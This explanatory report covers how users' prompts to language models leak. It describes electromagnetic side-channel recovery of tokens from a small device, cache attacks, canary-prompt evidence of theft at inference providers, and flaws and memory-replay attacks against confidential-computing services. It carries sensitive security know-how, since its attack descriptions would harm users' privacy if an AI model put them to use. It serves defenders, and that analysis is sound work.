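Other attacks use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine share. Alhalawani and colleagues cite work by Adiletta and Sunar (2025), who monitored which entries a language model looked up and recovered up to 40% of English text. The attacker must run a program on the same hardware as the model.

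### Emissions from a small computer

Running the whole model on the user's own device removes the network observer and the operator as potential attackers. Alhalawani and colleagues tested whether this also protects the user from someone who can put a probe beside the device. A processor gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it handles.

An attack reported in October 2026 used a small loop-shaped probe to take measurements from a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, running Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B. The probe sat against the underside of the circuit board, at the processor. The attack targets the last step in generating each token, when the model multiplies its final hidden state by a large table to get one score per token in the vocabulary. This step took about 22.5 milliseconds, long enough for more than 11 million measurements.

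The attacker first records a similar device while it generates known words. Alhalawani and colleagues made 120,750 such recordings, covering 50 sensitive words such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". They converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image of each frequency's strength over time, and trained an image classifier on the spectrograms. The classifier identified the correct word in 97.2% of new recordings. Networks trained on the raw signal were correct only 5 to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, so a designer who tested only those networks would have thought the device leaked almost nothing.

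This classifier can only choose among its 50 words. A second method estimates the hidden state from the recording and multiplies it by the model's published output matrix to rank all 128,256 tokens. The table shows how much training each method needs to identify the 50 words.

| Method | 100 recordings per word | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 50 words | 66.1% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
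| Choosing among all tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

The second method did much worse on 25 words left out of training. The best version never ranked the right token in its top five, but ranked it in the top 100 in 67% of recordings. That greatly narrows the choice from 128,256 tokens, but falls well short of reading the text. Wrong guesses can still reveal the topic. For "clinic", an intermediate version suggested words such as "doctor" and "patient". The 50-word classifier also tended to give confident predictions for medical words absent from its training data, so an attacker could learn that the conversation was about health without learning the word.

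Alhalawani and colleagues then tried to recover the prompt from the estimated hidden state, much as Morris and colleagues did from output probabilities. They trained the recovery network in software, on about 2.7 million prompts run through the public model. In 1,024 tests, 88.7% of the recovered prompts contained the right keyword, and their average similarity in meaning to the originals was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.

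These figures are weak evidence about ordinary prompts. Every test prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by one keyword, and the attack recorded the moment when the model produced that keyword, so identifying the keyword in the prompt was much the same as reading the output. Because the wording was fixed, each keyword also always gave the same hidden state, and the attack only had to distinguish a small set of states. Recovering a question that a patient wrote in their own words would be a far harder test.

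The researchers also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed and having the device signal when the last step began. They expect that attackers could succeed without this help and despite differences between recording sessions, but did not demonstrate it. They also expect GPUs to be harder to attack. They suggest shielding the device, doing the multiplications in a random order or masking the numbers, but did not test these defenses.

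The experiment is most relevant to devices that strangers can reach, such as one in a clinic's waiting room. An attacker is unlikely to get close enough to hold a probe against the circuit board of a computer in a locked house.

### Secrets planted in prompts

The operator of an ordinary cloud service can read users' prompts without inverting any features. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) cites leaked internal documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Outsiders can also gain access. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a second security incident at Fireworks AI. The incident exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI in Notion, a note-taking app, and many of the people who wrote those messages had probably never heard of Fireworks.

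Users can't normally tell whether someone has copied their prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a campaign by the security company Dragos that made some copying visible.

1. The researchers created working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, which logged every attempt to use them. They also created unique web links.
2. They put a different set of these secrets in each prompt and noted the model, the route and the privacy setting.
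3. They waited for someone to use a secret. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any attempt meant that somebody had obtained the prompt.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes a study in which researchers sent about two million canary prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. They also traced the companies that each prompt passed through. They followed about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they could not identify.

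By planting secrets in AI prompts, Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They tried some of the planted keys within hours. Dragos believes they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

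At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a setting called zero data retention, under which a provider should not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. This setting does not protect prompts from someone who copies them as they arrive. In the largest theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests at the point of entry, but KBY Technologies notes that this interpretation has not been confirmed as the cause.

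Sellers on an open marketplace for AI inference obtained prompts without a break-in by offering models at the lowest price and switching on logging. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's test servers. Dragos also found that a routing company was sending some requests to this marketplace without disclosing it. The company told Dragos that it had stopped.

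### What a used secret can prove

A planted secret is strong evidence that a prompt leaked, but much weaker evidence of who was responsible.

| What the researchers see | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a planted key | Somebody obtained the prompt or the key | Who did, and often at which point on the route |
| A system opens a planted link | Something extracted the link from the prompt | Whether a person read the rest |
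| Nobody uses the secret | Very little | Whether someone copied the prompt and ignored the bait |

Comparing several secrets can narrow the possibilities. For example, one server used keys almost simultaneously that had been sent to two different providers, which suggests that a single attacker had compromised both. But this method can't detect a thief who takes medical questions or company plans and ignores the keys. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and they don't give a breach rate because the researchers chose which services to test and how much to send to each.

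The case of an unnamed Chinese AI lab shows how hard it is to interpret an opened link. Between July and October, its systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as no data collection or zero data retention. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and within two minutes people had opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

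MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has offered an explanation for similar behaviour, although Dragos has not said which lab it meant. According to *Data Processing Incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax says its security monitoring extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. It says it recorded only links and network addresses, and that it has deleted the links and switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed. Such a log could also explain the link in the chat, even if nobody kept the full prompt. But even on this account, part of a prompt marked for zero retention stayed in a log, and a link can itself be private.

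Dragos sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but other companies have confirmed parts of its account. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent at Together AI, a hosting company, accidentally published a credential. An intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July, including five of the planted secrets. The intruder could steal these prompts only because Together had collected and kept them for software testing.

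OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, acted on the findings by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. It announced this on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of the 125 were included as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of confirmed leaks. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and says it will run similar tests continuously. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found.

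Every company that handles a request can read the whole prompt and answer, but a privacy setting binds only the company that agreed to it. A user of a routing service may therefore depend on promises from companies whose names they don't know.

### Services that should be unable to read the prompt

Several companies now offer to replace the promise with protected hardware. Before sending a prompt, their customers can check the server using attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which code is running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an ideal arrangement in which the provider publishes its source code, so that anyone can check that the attested program matches it. Public logs would also record the signed statements and changes to the code, so that an auditor could later find out what ran on a given day.

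Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added such a service in September 2026. The company sells businesses a dedicated copy of its models, which now runs on protected Intel or AMD processors together with Nvidia GPUs in their own protected mode. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director as saying that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see any customer data.

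According to the director, every answer comes with an attestation report covering the hardware, software and security policies. An Intel service also checks that the protected machine matches the approved configuration when it starts. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens only at startup or for every request. A startup check cannot detect what happens to the program afterwards.

Customers can verify parts of the setup with open-source tools. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves its models, so auditors can look for code that logs or exports data. Until it does, outsiders can't fully check what the attested program does with a prompt.

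Larger companies are moving in the same direction. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published white papers on it. Tests and white papers are statements of intent, and outsiders can examine much less in them than in a running service with public code.

### When the protection is off, or the program has a flaw

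Phala, which sells only inference on protected hardware, was apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed. According to Miller, the server the attackers reached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attackers also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. Another developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic.

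Miller argues that the hardware would have stopped this theft if Phala had used it properly. That is plausible, since anyone copying incoming requests would then have seen only encrypted ones. But if so, users depended on a setting they probably never checked. If a customer sends a readable prompt to a routing service, that service, not the customer, is in a position to check the attestation, and it can read the prompt.

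NEAR AI, which runs a similar service, had the protection on, but an attacker still got in. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside the protected hardware. On 8 November, the attacker could have observed the requests that one server was processing, including confidential ones. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored conversations from its chat service, but the attacker did download the account details of about 100 users, and the chat histories of 18 AI agents on an older system without protected hardware.

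NEAR AI says that protected hardware keeps out the operator and the machine's other software, but not someone who takes over the program inside. Attestation would not have warned a user, because a flawed program still has a valid fingerprint. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw and says it will examine the software as rigorously as the hardware.

These two incidents can't show whether protected services are safer than ordinary ones. Miller estimates that providers using protected hardware carry 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic, so one such company among three removals seems high for that share. But one case is far too few for a comparison, and a provider that publishes its code and incident reports also makes its failures easier to find.

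### Physical attacks on the hardware

The operator can also attack the hardware directly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the server and uses an interposer, a small device connected between the processor and its memory, to replay old encrypted data. The attack affects Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

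An attacker who cannot decrypt data can still do harm by replaying it. Suppose a protected program stores the setting "sharing on" and later overwrites it with "sharing off". If the attacker puts the old encrypted value back in memory, the program may act on "sharing on" again. The old value was genuine when the processor wrote it, so it decrypts correctly. The hardware needs a way to detect that the value is out of date.

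Installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine. The people best placed to do it are those who own or maintain the machine, the same people these services claim to exclude. Cohere's service uses TDX or SEV-SNP for its processors, so the attack is relevant to its claim that even the operator cannot see the data. The attack does not by itself show that anyone could read a Cohere customer's prompts, because that would depend on what the attacker could make the protected program do, and the GPUs have separate protection.

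### Private messages and outside checks

A messaging app raises a further problem, because each conversation belongs to several people. Portnoy and Klosowski took up this case for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (September 2026). They note that end-to-end encryption helps guarantee mathematically that the company running the app can't read the messages. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but they doubt that protected hardware resolves the conflict when a feature needs a company's server.

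With end-to-end encryption the company never has the key, whereas a server with protected hardware does decrypt the messages, so their privacy depends on the chip, the program and how the operator has set them up. Consent is also harder to obtain. If one member of a group asks an assistant to summarise the chat, the server processes everyone's messages, although the others had no chance to check the attestation or refuse.

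Providers generally answer such doubts by inviting people to verify their systems. NEAR AI, for example, publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service. This is a better answer than a privacy policy, but it works only if competent people check the systems. Miller knows of only one professional audit in this area, a 2025 review of dstack, software that both NEAR AI and Phala build on. Miller also knows of no private-inference provider with a bug bounty programme for these systems.

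Volunteers do most of the checking, and they have come close to preventing harm. The makers of teemoon, an app for using NEAR AI, reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases. They noted in August that some of SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only one other program shielded those functions from outside requests. But they missed a flaw in that program and did not notice that one of the functions could run an attacker's code, and an attacker used both weaknesses in November.

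A longer-lasting flaw affected Venice, a company that resells private inference and advertises end-to-end encryption between the user and the protected hardware. A researcher known as KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's own server rewrote it. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could have substituted a different key and read the answers. None of the four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's, had found the problem.
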